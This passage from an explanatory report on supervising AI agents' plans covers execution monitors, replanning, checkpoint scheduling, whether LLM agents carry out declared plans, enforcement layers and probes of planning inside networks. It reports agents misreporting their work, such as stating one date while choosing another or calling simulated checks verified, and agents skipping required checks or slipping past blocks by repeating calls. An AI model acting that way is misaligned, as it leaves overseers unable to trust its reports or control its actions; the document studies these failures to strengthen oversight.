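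Veloso and colleagues ran small demonstrations, some on artificial problems and some on a simple but realistic military one. When a shortcut appeared during planning, the planner with monitors found a solution sooner, though it saved less time the later the shortcut appeared. When a condition that the plan depended on disappeared, planning without monitors produced faulty plans. The researchers had not yet worked out how a planner should decide whether to respond when a monitor fires. If it switched plans whenever an old option improved, its supervisor could face frequent changes of plan.

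Still, a monitor on a rejected option gives her a good explanation with almost no extra work. The display could read, "Live copy rejected on Friday because no extra capacity was available. Capacity became available at 11:20." This is a dated contrastive explanation, and she can check both statements.

### When the goal changes

The monitors described so far keep the goal fixed. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) describes an agent, ARTUE, that can also choose new goals. In goal-driven autonomy, the agent repeatedly compares what it expected with what it observes, and looks for an explanation when they differ. It uses the explanation to propose new goals, then decides which of its old and new goals to pursue. For example, if a convoy is delivering equipment and an escort ship detects an unknown vessel, the agent might abandon the delivery,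 or hold the convoy back while the escorts identify the vessel.

In this cycle, the explanation largely determines what the agent does next. If the 212 missing records are orders that arrived after the copy, the agent keeps its original goal and only needs to run another transfer. If the new server's disk is failing, the agent may adopt the goal of protecting the records and give up the Monday deadline. If the agent reports only "move postponed: records missing", it leaves out the explanation, which is the step the manager most needs to check. She should see it along with the evidence for it and any other explanation that would fit the same evidence.

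An agent should also drop a goal when its reason for adopting it no longer holds. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) proposes building monitors for such goals from the agent's explanation of what caused the discrepancy. If a technician finds at 3 a.m. that the disk is healthy, a monitor of this kind could prompt the agent to reconsider Monday's deadline. Without one, the agent might go on protecting the records from a fault that doesn't exist.

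ARTUE performed well in a Navy training simulation, and each of its components contributed to the result, but the test did not measure how well people could supervise it. Research on explanation has mostly addressed other problems. The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues explicitly excludes goal reasoning, explanations of plans that fail, and issues that arise during execution. Methods for deciding when to change a plan are therefore better developed than evidence on how to explain the change to a person.

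### Finding the trigger in an LLM agent's text

In many LLM agents, the program doesn't record when the plan changes. *DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging teams of LLM agents, has a second language model read the log and label each step as initial planning, a plan update, execution or something else, with a reason for each step labeled as initial planning or a plan update. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) has a judging model examine the results and error messages that preceded each new plan, identify what triggered the change, and assess whether that trigger justified it.

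A judge's explanation of why an agent changed its plan can save a supervisor a long search, but it is a reconstruction. If the judge finds a failed count just before a new plan, it will naturally name the count as the trigger, and it will usually be right. But it may still name the count when the agent changed course because of an instruction it had read an hour earlier.

Some planning systems have a separate component for replanning, so a supervisor at least knows where to look for revisions. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an agent that writes a plan, carries out one step, passes the result to a replanner and repeats. The developers found it hard to stop the replanner from altering finished steps, and relied on precise instructions to prevent it. A safer design would store finished steps where the model can't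 edit them and accept only new future steps from it. The program also shortened the accumulated observations to half the model's context window, so on a long job the result that caused an early revision could be gone when the agent revised the plan again.

The agent can also state what triggered a change as it revises its plan. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each new version of a plan points to the step whose result prompted it. This pointer is much easier to use than a few thousand lines of trace, but the agent writes it and may name a plausible cause instead of the real one.

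### Triggers set in advance

A supervisor can rely more on a trigger that someone wrote down before the run and that an ordinary program checks. Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008), in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, express such conditions in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "eventually" to the usual logical ones. For the migration, two conditions might be:

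- always: downtime so far ≤ 1 hour
- always: if the applications have switched, then within 10 minutes a test order succeeds

The manager can read both in plain language on Friday. If either fails on Saturday night, the program raises an alert, regardless of what the agent has written about it, if anything.

*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) applies declared conditions to LLM agents that share information. It addresses an easily missed fault in which an agent has up-to-date information but follows a plan based on an older version. For example, the marketing department might move its sale to Sunday and the agent's notes might record the new date, while the agent's plan, written before the change, still includes closing the shop on Sunday morning. In the paper's system, PLANFENCE, each plan carries a list of the records it depends on. Before a protected action, PLANFENCE requests the current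 versions from the owners of those records. If a version differs, the agent has to plan again, and if a mismatch remains, PLANFENCE blocks the action.

The manager would then get an exact reason for the change: "sale calendar updated since this plan was made". However, this protects only against changes to items on the list. If the agent never recorded that its plan depended on the sale calendar, the versions will match and the action will go ahead.

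### Measuring how much of the plan changed

Once there are two versions of a plan, a program can compare them. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) gives a measure from a 2006 paper by Fox and others, which counts the actions dropped from the old plan π and those added in the new plan π′:

difference = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

Plan stability is high when this number is low. Stability is useful partly because it makes a new plan easier to check against the old one. A manager who has already read a 127-step plan would rather read four new steps than another 127.

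Repair generally keeps more of the plan than replanning does. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) summarises two sets of experiments. In one of the 2006 tests, involving drivers and deliveries, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66%. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), Yuan and others tested travel-planning agents whose bookings fell through. Repair preserved 86–92% of the itinerary and replanning 57–65%. Hierarchical repair also succeeded at least as often as replanning, except when several things went wrong together and the strongest model did the replanning. For most single failures, then, repair seems to keep the plan stable without making success less likely, but after a compound failure the manager may have to accept a plan she doesn't recognise.

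A small difference doesn't mean a small decision. When the count fails, only two steps of the migration remain, which are to redirect the applications and place a test order. The possible responses change the remaining plan by very different amounts:

| Response | Steps dropped | Steps added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the orders table again, count it on both servers and compare | 0 | 4 | 4 |
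| Copy and check all forty tables again with the shop closed | 0 | 121 | 121 |
| Postpone the move | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Accept the gap and switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last response loses 212 orders but gets a perfect score for stability because the agent changed its goal from "every customer record" to "nearly every customer record" without changing any steps. Postponing the move scores better than a harmless repair, even though it misses the deadline.

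A display of differences should therefore put changes to the goal, the limits and the hard-to-undo actions at the top, with the step count below. For the repair, the manager might see "Goal and deadline unchanged. Orders table recopied because 212 records were missing. Switch delayed by 40 minutes." Users of LLM agents have asked for views like this.

### When to stop and wait for a person

An agent that asks about every change is tedious to supervise, but one that never asks may build hours of work on a mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of when to ask as a problem of saving time. This project is separate from the structured questions about trade-offs described above.

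In an initial study, eight people supervised three commercial and open-source agents on tasks such as booking a trip. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, people typically read the history from the beginning until they found the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. One frequent error was that an agent's description of an action didn't match what it had done. For example, an agent reported choosing July 4 when the screenshot showed July 9. A checkpoint that displayed only the agent's description would not have revealed this error.

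The arithmetic behind the problem is simple. If an agent has a 5% chance of an error at each of ten steps, it completes all ten correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A check only at the end therefore finds at least one error in about 40% of runs. Every step from the first error onward has to be redone, and an extra check halfway reduces that waste:

| Chance of an error at each step | Runs with at least one error | Average steps to redo, check at end only | Average steps to redo, extra check after step 5 |
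|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

These averages don't include new errors made during the rework. At a 5% error rate, the extra check saves about one step of work per run on average. At 1%, it saves about a quarter of a step, so it is worthwhile only if the person can check very quickly.

Zhou and colleagues' model also counts the person's time. Suppose she has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes at step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

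*T*(*i*, *j*) = check + P(no error) × *T*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [find + correct + redo + *T*(*m* − 1)]

Here *T*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* onward, and the sum covers each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance that its first error comes at step *m* is *p*<sup>*m*−*i*−1</sup>(1 − *p*). The program starts at the last step, which always has a check, and works backward to find the best next checkpoint from every position. If the agent revises its plan, the program recalculates the schedule for the remaining steps.

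In the main study, 48 participants each supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They did each kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and errors, so the timing of checks was the main difference. The checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

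| Where the error occurred | Effect of the checkpoints on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Almost all of the gain came from catching early errors. This suggests checking an agent soon after it replaces its plan, because it is then on the early steps of a new one.

The 13.5% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. Both runs in each comparison contained an error, but the study estimates that about a third of such tasks would finish without one, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. The simulated agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, a range based on trial runs with systems from 2025. More reliable agents need fewer checks. For a 16-step task, the model's schedule stops at nearly every step when reliability is 70% or less, and only at the end when it reaches 99%. In further simulations, this schedule was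 only slightly better than the best schedule with randomly placed checks, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions.

The model also assumes that a person who checks a step always judges it correctly. In the preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The model counts only time, although a mistaken switch could make the company lose its records. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

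A rough calculation shows why. Let *q* be the chance that an action is wrong, *r* the chance that the supervisor would notice, and *L* the loss if nobody stops it. Waiting for her is worthwhile when

*q* × *r* × *L* > cost of waiting.

If the switch has a 1% chance of destroying records worth $100,000, and the manager would catch half of such mistakes, waiting saves $500 on average. Closing the shop for half an hour costs $200 if it loses $400 an hour, so the agent should wait. If a poor display means she would notice only one mistake in ten, waiting saves $100 on average, which is less than it costs. A better display may therefore justify more interruptions.

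The four kinds of change should have different defaults. An agent can retry a step that is safe to repeat, up to a limit such as three attempts. It can make a repair and report it, as long as the repair stays within Friday's limits and doesn't touch a step that is hard to undo. A replacement plan should wait for approval unless the manager approved it in advance as a fallback. A change of goal or a decision to accept a result that falls short of the goal should always wait for approval, even if no step changes.

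For smaller changes, an agent can inform people without stopping. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched their agents work, but participants mostly found the agents' traces illegible. The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists decisions the agent has made without being told to. In a trial with 16 people, Sidecar helped participants notice what they had left out of their instructions, and they felt more involved in the work. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly from working out how the panel's suggestions related to the main task. A panel like this could suit a repair at 1:40 if the manager is at her desk, but not if she is asleep.

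An agent that stops also needs to leave the system in a safe state while it waits. Before the switch, it can reopen the shop on the old server and keep the new copy for inspection. Halfway through the switch there is no safe state, so the agent should ask before it starts. On Friday, the manager can decide whom the agent should call, how long it should wait for a reply, and which server should take orders if nobody answers.

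## Does the agent carry out the plan it shows?

Nothing in a typical LLM agent forces it to carry out the plan the database manager approves on Friday. Two studies from 2026 measured how much of such a plan agents carry out. In one, the model wrote its own plan, as the migration agent does. In the other, people wrote the plan and put it in the agent's instructions, as a company would with a fixed procedure for moving databases.

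### Plans that the model wrote

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave the same tasks to three language models under three conditions. In the first, the model had no plan and chose each action from what it had observed so far. In the second, it wrote a plan and then worked in the same way, with the plan in view. In the third, a program passed the task to an executor built for that kind of plan, so the plan controlled what the model did next. The model could choose from four kinds:

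- A predefined plan is a fixed list that the agent may not change.
- A sequential plan proceeds one step at a time, and the agent may revise the remaining steps.
- A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers.
- A search plan consists of several complete alternatives. The executor tries each one from a fresh start, and a judging model picks the best attempt.

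For the second condition, a rule-based program matched each plan's steps to the actions taken. A run passed only if all the matched steps appeared in the declared order. Extra actions between them were allowed. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the three models.

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
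| Tasks on websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| Software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out the 12% that the model Gemma scored on software faults. Some figures for long plans come from very few runs.

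The rate declines with plan length partly because a run fails if a single step is missing. An agent that carried out each step with 99% reliability would complete all 127 steps of the migration in 28% of runs. But Gemma's rate on household chores fell from 50% for plans of 4–5 steps to 5% for plans of 6–7, a much steeper drop than a constant error rate would produce. Longer plans were also more often hierarchical, and the step-by-step loop preserved hierarchical plans especially badly.

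The test also counts legitimate changes against sequential plans, which by definition allow the agent to change later steps. Even if an agent revised such a plan for a good reason, the program compared its actions with the original. But legitimate replanning can't account for the whole gap, because predefined plans don't allow such changes and didn't do well either. In the four combinations of model and benchmark with at least 60 predefined plans per round, only 26% to 30% of those plans passed.

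The size of the gap is uncertain because people can't agree on what counts as keeping to a plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the household runs and disagreed on 29. Their agreement score was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's agreement scores with the two annotators were 0.31 and 0.34.

A judging model rated the plans for household chores from 0 to 3, but the ratings were almost unrelated to success, with correlations no higher than 0.18. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's unenforced plans averaged 2.84, yet it completed only 48% of the tasks. A supervisor who approves a plan because it reads well may therefore learn very little about what will happen.

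### A score for following instructions

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied plans that people had written. They examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four models, most of them on 497 software faults from SWE-bench Verified. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. A program labelled each action with its phase and calculated three fractions:

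- *Coverage* is the share of the planned phases that appear at least once.
- *Order* is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- *Fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. Every kind of work that the plan doesn't mention lowers it.

The compliance score is the cube root of their product:

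score = (coverage × order × fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>

Suppose the migration agent copies the data, backs up the old server and switches, without verifying anything. It carries out three of the four planned phases, so coverage is 0.75. It copies before backing up, so at most two phases are in the right order (backup and switch, for example), and order is 2/4, or 0.5. It does nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The score is the cube root of the product of these three values (0.375), or about 0.72.

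That sounds tolerable for an agent that has moved a company's customers to an unchecked copy. Other cases are stranger:

| What the agent does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs up, copies, verifies, switches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus two useful kinds of check that the plan doesn't mention | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Backs up, copies, switches, then verifies | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
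| Copies, backs up, switches | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Backs up, copies, verifies 3 of 40 tables, switches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The score gives every phase equal weight and counts a phase as done once any action of that kind appears, so an agent that checks three tables gets full marks. An agent that verifies only after the switch outscores one that was more careful than its plan required. The score is better suited to comparing thousands of runs than to deciding about one migration. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal and not as something to maximise.

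The labels behind the score are at least reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels and the program's agreed almost perfectly (0.99). Classifying a single action is evidently much easier than judging whether a whole run kept to its plan.

### Following the plan and fixing the fault

The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests, which weren't part of the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault when the problem was easy. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but left out phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the plan.

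Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in successful runs than in failed ones. For the other two models, the difference could be due to chance. One of them, GPT-5 mini, followed the plan more closely in failed runs, apparently because it did so on harder faults, where it also failed more often. Comparing successes with failures therefore mixes the effect of the plan with the difficulty of the task. Changing the plan while keeping the tasks the same is a better test.

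Every model fixed fewer faults without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini because they went through much of the standard plan without being told to. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, and largest for DeepSeek-R1, even though that model had been the worst at following the plan when given one. A plan can evidently help a model that doesn't carry it out, perhaps by keeping it from stopping too early.

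An incomplete plan could be worse than none. When only the reproduction phase was deleted from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the fault less often than they did with no plan, and fixed fewer faults. They seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase. Similarly, if a manager deletes "test that the backup restores" because any competent agent would do it anyway, the agent may skip the test.

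The size of this effect varied widely between models. GPT-5 mini performed much worse without the validation phase, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1's performance collapsed under several of the altered plans, largely because it wrote commands in the wrong format, as it did on 349 faults when the reproduction phase was missing. Such formatting errors are a serious weakness in an agent, but they provide little evidence about its planning.

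Sensible additions could also lower success. Telling the agent to run the project's existing tests first made DeepSeek-V3 succeed less often, probably because the tests' long output led it to start repairing the test environment. Asking for a summary at the end made little difference for any model except DeepSeek-R1.

Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose problems are less likely to be in the models' training data. This comparison used only 31 faults, but it suggests that an agent may follow a plan less closely on an unfamiliar job than on a routine one.

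None of the seven models in the two studies was among the strongest of late 2026. Stronger models may lose track of a plan less often, but they may also find more good reasons to depart from one, so it isn't clear that their compliance would be higher.

### Why an agent leaves its plan

A deviation from the plan may be a sensible adaptation. One plan in Oota and colleagues' study had two routes for heating a tomato, one for a tomato in the fridge and one for a tomato on the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato on the countertop has no reason to complete the fridge route, but a strict check would require both. GPT-5 mini's shortcuts on easy faults may also be sensible adaptations.

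The agent may also lose track of its plan. The plan is near the beginning of a text that grows with every command and error message, so its influence on the next action may weaken. Researchers have also looked for this weakening in models' internal activity.

Training may instead have left the model with a habit that overrides the plan. Liu and colleagues told the agents to patch the code before reproducing the fault, but Devstral-small usually reproduced it first. In this case the habit was probably better than the instruction, but the same behavior would be harmful if a company had a good reason for its unusual procedure.

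All three causes can leave the same log. A check on the order of steps can show that verification is missing, but not why. A company could learn more by rerunning the job on a test copy of its database. If the missing step returns when the agent gets regular reminders of the plan, it had probably lost track of it. If the agent works in the same order without a plan, the cause is more likely habit. If it claims to have skipped the backup because a recent one existed, the testers can remove that backup and see whether the agent still skips the step. Each test needs several runs, because the same agent can behave differently on identical tasks.

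### Reminding the agent

The simplest remedy is to remind the agent of its plan. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, all four models fixed more faults. Compliance with the plan clearly improved for DeepSeek-V3 but stayed about the same for the other three, so reminders may work partly by bringing the agent back from side issues. *Drift No More?* (2025) also reports that reminders of the goal reduced drift in long conversations.

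Constant reminders take up space in the text the model reads. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a program that sends a reminder only after one of eight events, such as an agent declaring the job finished with items still open, or getting a plan approved and then not following it. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a second agent that keeps a separate record of requirements and open subgoals, and decides at regular intervals whether the first agent needs to see any of them again.

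A reminder only adds more text, so it should help more when the agent forgets the plan than when it acts out of habit. The reminder must also contain the current plan. If the manager approves a repair at 1:50 and the program keeps repeating Friday's version, the reminders will push the agent back towards steps she has already replaced.

### Noticing a deviation automatically

A program can also watch for departures from the shown plan and raise an alert. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compares the sequence of handovers between payment agents with the expected sequence, which reveals a skipped handover even when the payment goes through. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor that scores how far each action seems from the agent's current aim. The monitor is most sensitive to destructive actions and least sensitive to those that only gather information, and it limits how often it interrupts.

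Gradual drift is harder to catch than a skipped step because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, it builds up from actions that each look plausible at the time. People can't be relied on to catch it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what users expect, and the failures they rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice.

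An agent may also notice a problem and not fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through long runs. In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence against the mistaken belief or action appeared before the failure became visible. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of these runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that the distances it was checking were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

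An agent, tool or checking program flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs. A response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully undid the damage. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the false belief that caused the error. If an alert at 1:40 only prompts the migration agent to write another plan, the new plan may rest on the same wrong count. The alert should also stop the switch and show a person the belief in question.

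### Making the plan binding

Enforcement goes furthest, because it takes the choice of the next step partly away from the model. Oota and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash show what this did for success:

| Tasks completed | No plan | Plan without enforcement | Enforced, kind chosen by the model | Enforced, best single kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 48% | 72% | 92% (search) |
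| Mind2Web | 6% | 4% | 5% | 6% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 36% | 42% | 44% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 46% | 47% | 46% | 58% (search) |

Writing a plan without enforcing it made little difference and sometimes seemed to hurt. The rise from 48% to 92% needs careful interpretation. The researchers knew from the results which kind of plan worked best, but the models' own choices suited individual tasks no better than the same choices randomly shuffled across tasks. Search also made about 3.3 attempts at each household task. The extra attempts don't explain most of the gain, because three attempts without a plan, judged in the same way, reached only 53%. But each attempt started from a reset environment, which isn't possible with a live shop and its customers.

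On the household chores, hierarchical plans scored 84% with a single attempt, and predefined plans scored 56%. The predefined executor, which comes closest to only making an agent follow its list, beat the unenforced plans by about 8 percentage points. Most of the hierarchical plans' improvement over unenforced plans therefore seems to come from organising the work differently.

Enforcing the order of steps doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the plan. On the software faults, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's hierarchical plans averaged nearly 14 steps, and it completed about two within its action limit. It finished the whole plan in only 0.5% of runs, yet it fixed more faults with hierarchical plans than with any other kind. A supervisor could see a correct result beside an enforced plan that the agent mostly didn't carry out, so the display has to mark which steps are complete.

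Some systems enforce individual rules but do not control the rest of the plan. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), an agent handling a cancellation tries to skip a required check. The enforcement program blocks the call and lists the actions available at that point, and the agent then corrects itself. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) used seven models and rules written in temporal logic to test how strict such a program should be. When the program blocked a call that broke a rule and explained why, five models complied better, with the largest gains among the weakest, while two strong models did slightly worse. A stricter version, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, was the worst setting for four models because it left them no chance to recover.

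The milder version let a call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Agents rarely did, but the switch between servers needs a block that the agent can't bypass by repeating the call. A rule that something must happen eventually can't be judged until the run is over, so the barrier has to be "no switch before verification" rather than "verify the copy at some point". *PolicyGuide* (2026) shows that a check triggered only by certain actions misses any violation that occurs earlier. A check at the switch, for example, would come too late if the agent had already told customers that the shop will reopen at two.

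Enforcing a plan makes the agent less flexible. Predefined plans, the most rigid of the four kinds, had the lowest success for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on three of the four benchmarks. If the count comes up 212 records short, an agent that must follow a fixed list can't copy the orders table again, even though that is the obvious repair. Some executors loosen the rules to avoid getting stuck. *RunAgent* (2026) describes one that retries a failed step and eventually accepts a language model's answer in its place so that the plan can finish. In the migration, the "verify" step could then be ticked off based only on the model's answer.

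For this job, a company could make two conditions binding and let the agent change the rest of the plan. The switch command would stay locked until an ordinary program had compared all forty tables, so an agent that had counted only three tables couldn't run it. Nobody could delete the backup until the new server had run for a week. The agent could still recopy a table, change the order of the copies or add its own checks.

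## Can a plan be read from inside the model?

A lock on the switch command would stop the migration agent only when it tried to move customers to an unchecked copy. The database manager would rather know beforehand that the agent is going to skip the check, but she can't learn this from the displayed plan or the command log. That leaves two places to look, the network's internal activity and the text in which the model reasons before it acts.

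Discussions of internal activity often run together three claims, each harder to establish than the last:

- Researchers can decode a future step from the network's activity.
- The network uses that information when it chooses its actions.
- A supervisor can see the step early enough to act, in a form she understands.

A network's activity can contain information that the network doesn't use. If a network reads server logs, for example, someone could probably decode the day of the week from its activity, even if none of its decisions depend on the day.

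### Probes, controls and interventions

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from these numbers. Suppose researchers want to know whether the agent's activity at ten o'clock already indicates that it will verify the copy. They run the agent several hundred times on a test database, record the activations *h* at ten, and label each run with what the agent later did. A linear probe gives each label *k* a score,

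score<sub>*k*</sub> = *w*<sub>*k*</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>*k*</sub>,

and picks the label with the highest. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constants *b* to fit the recorded runs, and the researchers then test the probe on new ones.

A probe's accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. If the agent verifies the copy in 95% of runs, a probe that always predicts "verifies" is right 95% of the time. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models trained to write plans. Its probes predict whether a proposed action is valid at that point in the plan, and invalid actions often make up over 90% of the examples. The paper therefore uses the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the valid actions and is usually right when it labels an action valid.

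The probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's plan. If the agent skips verification whenever it is running late, a probe could learn to predict this from the number of tables still to copy, which anyone can see. To guard against this, researchers train a control probe in the same way on something that can't contain the network's plan, such as the raw input or the activations of a network with random weights. Only the amount by which the original probe outperforms the control is evidence about the network.

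To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it. They can add the probe's own weights for a label to the activations,

*h*′ = *h* + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>,

and see whether the behaviour changes to match. They can also set some activations to zero, or replace them with activations from another run, which is called activation patching. These tests need controls too, because a hard enough push in any direction can disrupt a network.

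### An agent that pushes boxes

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box on a grid onto a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure.

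Their probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the agent's own steps. Each probe used only the 32 activations for its square and had five possible outputs (four directions or "never"), so it had 160 weights, too few to solve a puzzle. The probes did far better than control probes trained on the board itself. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows over the whole board.

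Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the "never" direction to squares on the short route and pointed the agent, or a box, towards the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level.

| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route (random direction) | Box takes the long route (random direction) |
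|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% (34%) | 56% (32%) |
| 2 | 90% (30%) | 73% (31%) |
| 3 | 99% (28%) | 81% (4%) |

Results varied widely across the five random directions the researchers tried, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, especially for boxes in the first layer. The overall pattern is still hard to explain unless the network uses the information the probes read. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes they decoded also became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect of a plan.

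Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on harder levels and could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also measured how often a change to the information that a probe reads changes the agent's action to match:

| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Action changes as intended |
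|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's movement | 86% | 49% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72% | 7% |
| Which box comes next | 74% | 6% |
| Which target comes next | 54% | 5% |

The last two rows are the closest to subgoals. A display reading "next: the box by the door" would often be right, but changing the information behind it hardly affected what the agent did. A supervisor could use such a display to anticipate the agent's actions, but it wouldn't necessarily explain why the agent chose them.

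Part of the gap was due to the probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without one. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers directly changed the channels for the agent's movement, the action changed as intended in 53% of cases, compared with 21% at best for the earlier probe. That probe had combined channels that the network uses with others that only correlate with them. An intervention may therefore fail because it changes the wrong channels.

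Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 10% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41%.

There is strong evidence that plans can be decoded from this network and that the network uses them. But it is unusually easy to read. It has only about 1.3 million parameters, and its activations form a grid that matches the board, so researchers knew where to look for each step. A language model's activations have no comparable layout to show where each step of a plan is represented.

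### Finding the right move and playing another

An earlier study of chess had a less complete result. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the separate search that the program normally runs. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve but a weaker version could not.

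They then patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. The most revealing square was the one where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. Patching that square in one of the middle layers had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive unrelated square would have cut it only to about 37%. A probe could identify the landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found fainter traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and some evidence that the network considers more than one line of play.

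Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that the network got right. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at puzzles it got wrong. They checked which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 positions, which they call "forgotten puzzles", it would have played the winning move after an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the network was still looking ahead.

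The error came from a preference for safe play that grew stronger in the late layers. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved giving up a piece, compared with 26% of those the network solved. A separate output of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, favoured the winning move in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to weaken the preference for safety, the network played the winning move in 72% of these puzzles.

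A supervisor watching the middle layers would have wrongly expected a sacrifice. The network had represented the winning line and relied on it to some extent, but something else determined the move. The migration agent might similarly represent "verify all forty tables" but switch after three because of a habit from training. Anyone who builds a display from internal activity therefore has to check its predictions against what the system then does, including when the system makes mistakes.

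### Planned words in language models

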